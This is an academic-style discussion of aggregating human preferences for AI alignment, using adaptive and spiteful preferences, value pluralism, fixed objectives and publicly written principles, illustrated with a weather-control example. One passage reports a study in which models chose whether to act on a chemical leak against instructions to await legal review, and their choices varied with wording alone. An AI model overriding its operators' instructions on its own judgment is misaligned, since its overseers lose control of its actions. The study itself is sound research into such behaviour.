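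Such preferences can distort a sum of utilities. Suppose an agency can build flood defences for only one of two equally large villages. People in the rich village value the defences at 60, while people in the poor village, who have been flooded every spring and have stopped hoping for anything better, value them at 20. An agency that maximises the sum would protect the rich village, because years of neglect have lowered the value that people in the poor village place on protection.

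A defender of informed preferences could reply that the women in Nussbaum's example changed their minds when they learned more. But people can also adapt to what the organisers of such a programme expect, so not every change that follows one is a correction. Some adaptation is also harmless, as when a farmer moves to the mountains and comes to love snow. Elster proposed looking at how a preference arose, to separate resignation from deliberate efforts to change one's own tastes, but a ranking doesn't record that history. Sen and Nussbaum instead proposed judging people's situation by what they are able to do and be, such as drinking clean water, whether or not they ask for it.

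Some people want others to be harmed. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic experiments, including the Joy of Destruction game, that test whether people will make others worse off at a cost to themselves. Suppose 1,000 people would each gain 1 unit from seeing a rival town's ten riverside houses flooded, and the ten owners would each lose 50. The gains total 1,000 and the losses 500, so a machine that maximised the sum would flood the houses.

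Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Ng goes further and argues that social evaluation should ignore all concern for others' welfare, kind or malicious. Either rule protects the houses, but to apply it the developer has to know why people hold their preferences. Their answers don't reveal this, since the spiteful hotel owner who wants rain on a rival's guests gives the same answer as a farmer who needs rain for a crop.

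Excluding preferences also weakens the argument for adding utilities. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that society follows any preference that everyone shares. If the developer removes the parts of people's preferences that concern others, the machine may choose an outcome that everyone, all things considered, ranks below another available one. A supporter of the exclusion has to say that society should follow a unanimous preference only when the individual preferences behind it deserve respect.

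### Choices that don't reveal a preference

Economists sometimes treat choice as basic and a preference ordering as just a formal description of it, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) argued against inferring preferences from choices this way, because people also follow rules of conduct that leave everyone better off.

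For example, suppose a valley has a drought and the council asks people not to water their gardens. Each resident would rather water their own garden, whatever the neighbours do. But if everybody watered, the reservoir would run dry, so they all hold back. An observer who inferred what they want from their behaviour would conclude that they prefer brown lawns. A weather machine trained on that conclusion would get less reward for making rain.

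A theorist could describe the choice as a preference for keeping to the rule, but the developer would still have to separate the wish to cooperate from the wish for a green lawn. *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games* (Salonia, 2024) models people who choose whatever they would want everyone to choose, and shows how to describe their behaviour formally without assuming that they want its immediate consequences.

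Annotators also follow rules, so a contractor who marks a refusal as better than a full answer may just be applying the written guidelines. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that annotators' comparisons are usually judgements about how well an answer meets a standard, such as truthfulness, rather than personal preferences.

### Rankings as evidence

This suggests that we can keep using rankings if we treat them as evidence about what is good, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. The driver's preference is then good evidence that he wants to get home, but poor evidence that the ford is safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold a similar view. They think preferences can serve as proxies for values but not as the target.

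If answers are evidence, the best way to combine them depends on the question. Suppose a town must decide whether its dam is safe, and everyone judges independently. If three engineers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. If 1,001 residents are each right only 45% of the time, their majority is right less than once in 1,000 times, and adding more such residents makes it even less likely to be right. A developer should listen to the engineers about the dam, but the engineers have no special knowledge of how much the residents value their homes.

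Many questions mix the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators for harmful language from the people it harms most, partly because they tend to know more about it. If most annotators don't notice a slur, counting everyone equally will train the system to miss it too. Choosing annotators this way answers the objection about ignorance, but someone then has to decide which questions have a right answer and who knows it.

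### Several values and one number

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values with no common measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Gains in political freedom don't seem to convert into an amount of material security, or vice versa.

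A single reward usually requires a conversion. Suppose a flood-control system can lose lives or part of a historic town, and its reward is

$$r=-(\text{deaths})-k\times(\text{share of the town lost}).$$

If *k* is 50, losing the whole town counts the same as 50 deaths. A larger *k* makes the town worth more lives, but any *k* above zero sets an exchange rate between the town and lives. The developer could instead put lives strictly first, but that rule violates continuity. The system would then sacrifice the whole town to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of one death.

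A person with many values can still meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and a utility function can then represent their overall judgments with a single number for each outcome. A single number won't work if their values don't settle how some outcomes rank, or if the weights they give those values change with their role. For example, a flood warden may put strangers first on duty and her own children first at home.

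Defenders of a single reward can reply that a system that acts has to make trade-offs anyway. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans point out in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) that any system with the power to decide expresses some policy through its behaviour. In one of their tests, an AI system monitoring a factory detects a developing chemical leak. It is under instructions to wait for legal review, but the chemicals may escape in the meantime. Either choice is defensible, including the choice to do nothing.

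They tested nine leading models on this and two other scenarios. They rewrote each scenario in five ways without changing its moral content, and raised the stakes in five steps. For the leak, the steps ran from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran every combination in the ambiguous version 100 times. No model behaved coherently across all three scenarios, and in the worst case rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points. These were short scripted tests, so real deployments may differ, but the results suggest that when a ranking is left out, the wording of a message can determine what a model does.

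This is a good reason to state trade-offs openly, but it doesn't prove that every choice contains a ranking. Someone torn between two disasters may pick one without thinking it better. A system could also return the choice to the person, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should do when someone faces a hard decision about their own life. That is reasonable for choosing a country, but during a chemical leak, the delay in waiting for an answer may determine the outcome.

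### Fixed objectives above preferences

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that some objectives should not depend on people's preferences. It proposes that a system should be as competent as possible while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. No amount of approval or success can compensate for breaking one of these constraints, and the system should refuse if it can't help without doing so. As long as it meets these requirements, it can adapt to people's language, customs and legitimate differences in values.

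A town's hotel owners may prefer a forecast of sun to an accurate flood warning. A forecaster trained on their approval would learn to reassure them. Grading the forecaster on whether the floods arrived would avoid this, because a forecast doesn't affect the weather. But grading by results alone could reward exaggeration, because a frightening forecast makes more people leave. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a constraint rather than as one goal among several.

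They also argue that some widely held values are harmful. They cite estimates that about 80% of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults believe raising a child properly requires physical punishment. They object to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' negotiated standards because even a fair procedure may endorse such values if the people negotiating hold them.

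The proposed floor may not exclude everything its defenders want it to. They mention laws against same-sex relationships as an example of harmful values. But they define lawfulness as authorities applying rules predictably and impersonally, and a state could enforce such a law that way. A system could also describe the law accurately and honestly. Ruling out support for it seems to require a further commitment, such as equal rights, which has no external measure of the kind they propose.

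Someone must also choose the objectives. Kazeev and Phan concede that their list comes from a particular tradition, but reply that its items differ from ordinary preferences because each can be tested against something other than public opinion. Accuracy can be checked against reality, and competence against results. This is convincing for the flood forecast, but it doesn't determine how likely a flood must be before the town evacuates. Lowering that threshold leaves fewer people in danger but causes more false alarms. Kazeev and Phan accept that when people dispute a goal, choosing it is a legitimate value trade-off. The dispute between the farmers and the holidaymakers is of this kind, so the floor doesn't resolve it.

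*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks. A system can pursue its stated objective perfectly and still serve one group while harming another. On this view, the remedy includes institutions through which the people affected can contest the objective. Kazeev and Phan suggest that developers publish their objectives and let people challenge them, which would provide part of this remedy.

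### Standards that people negotiate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving each system standards that fit its role and letting the people affected negotiate them. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should help its user, admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave room for the user's values to change, and refuse to harm others. The standards could also give some people a veto, so that writers, for instance, could block the copying of their work.

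They expect people to agree on standards more easily than on a scale for ranking every outcome. But if people in the valley agreed to ban floods, they would still have to decide between rain, sun and snow, and the result of their negotiations may depend on what happens if the talks fail.

Suppose the machine stays off unless every group agrees to a setting, and nobody can offer compensation. Whichever group prefers the natural weather will reject any change, so the machine will stay off. The holidaymakers will refuse if it is sunny, the farmers if it is raining, and the skiers if it is snowing. Compensation could help, since farmers who need rain might pay the holidaymakers for their lost sunshine. But it favours people who can afford to pay, so the negotiators would first have to agree on who owes whom.

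Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss what to do when people don't agree on the standards a system should follow. If the system has little effect on other people, each group can use its own standards. If it has larger effects, they hope people will at least agree on minimum safety standards. A developer could also use the standards that people would hypothetically agree to. But working those out requires estimating what each group wants and how much it would concede, which brings back the problem of weighing one group against another.

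### Principles written with public input

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes an attempt to let the public write an AI system's principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. A program grouped participants who voted similarly. The researchers favoured proposals with support across the groups, turned them into a list of principles, and trained a model on it.

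They measured support across groups by multiplying the share who agreed in each group:

$$C(s)=\prod_g P(\text{agree with } s\mid g).$$

In the valley, this measure would give a ban on floods the highest possible score, 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. "Choose rain over sun" would score 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, although 65% of people agree with it. The measure protects small groups from the majority, but it is still a rule for combining opinions, and the result depends on how the program divides people into groups. "Choose sun over snow" scores 0 if skiers form their own group. If the program puts them with the holidaymakers, 58% of the combined group and all the farmers agree, so the score rises to 0.58.

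Conflicts can also return during training. In Anthropic's original method for training on written principles, a model compares two answers using a principle drawn at random, and developers fit a reward to many such comparisons. Suppose the valley's list includes "protect crops", "please visitors" and "keep the ski slopes open", and a model applying these principles ranks the weather as farmers, holidaymakers and skiers do, respectively. If the method draws all three equally often, rain, sun and snow tie, as they did for the visitor with three moods. If it draws them in proportion to the groups' sizes, sun gets the highest reward, as in the fit to the valley's own answers.
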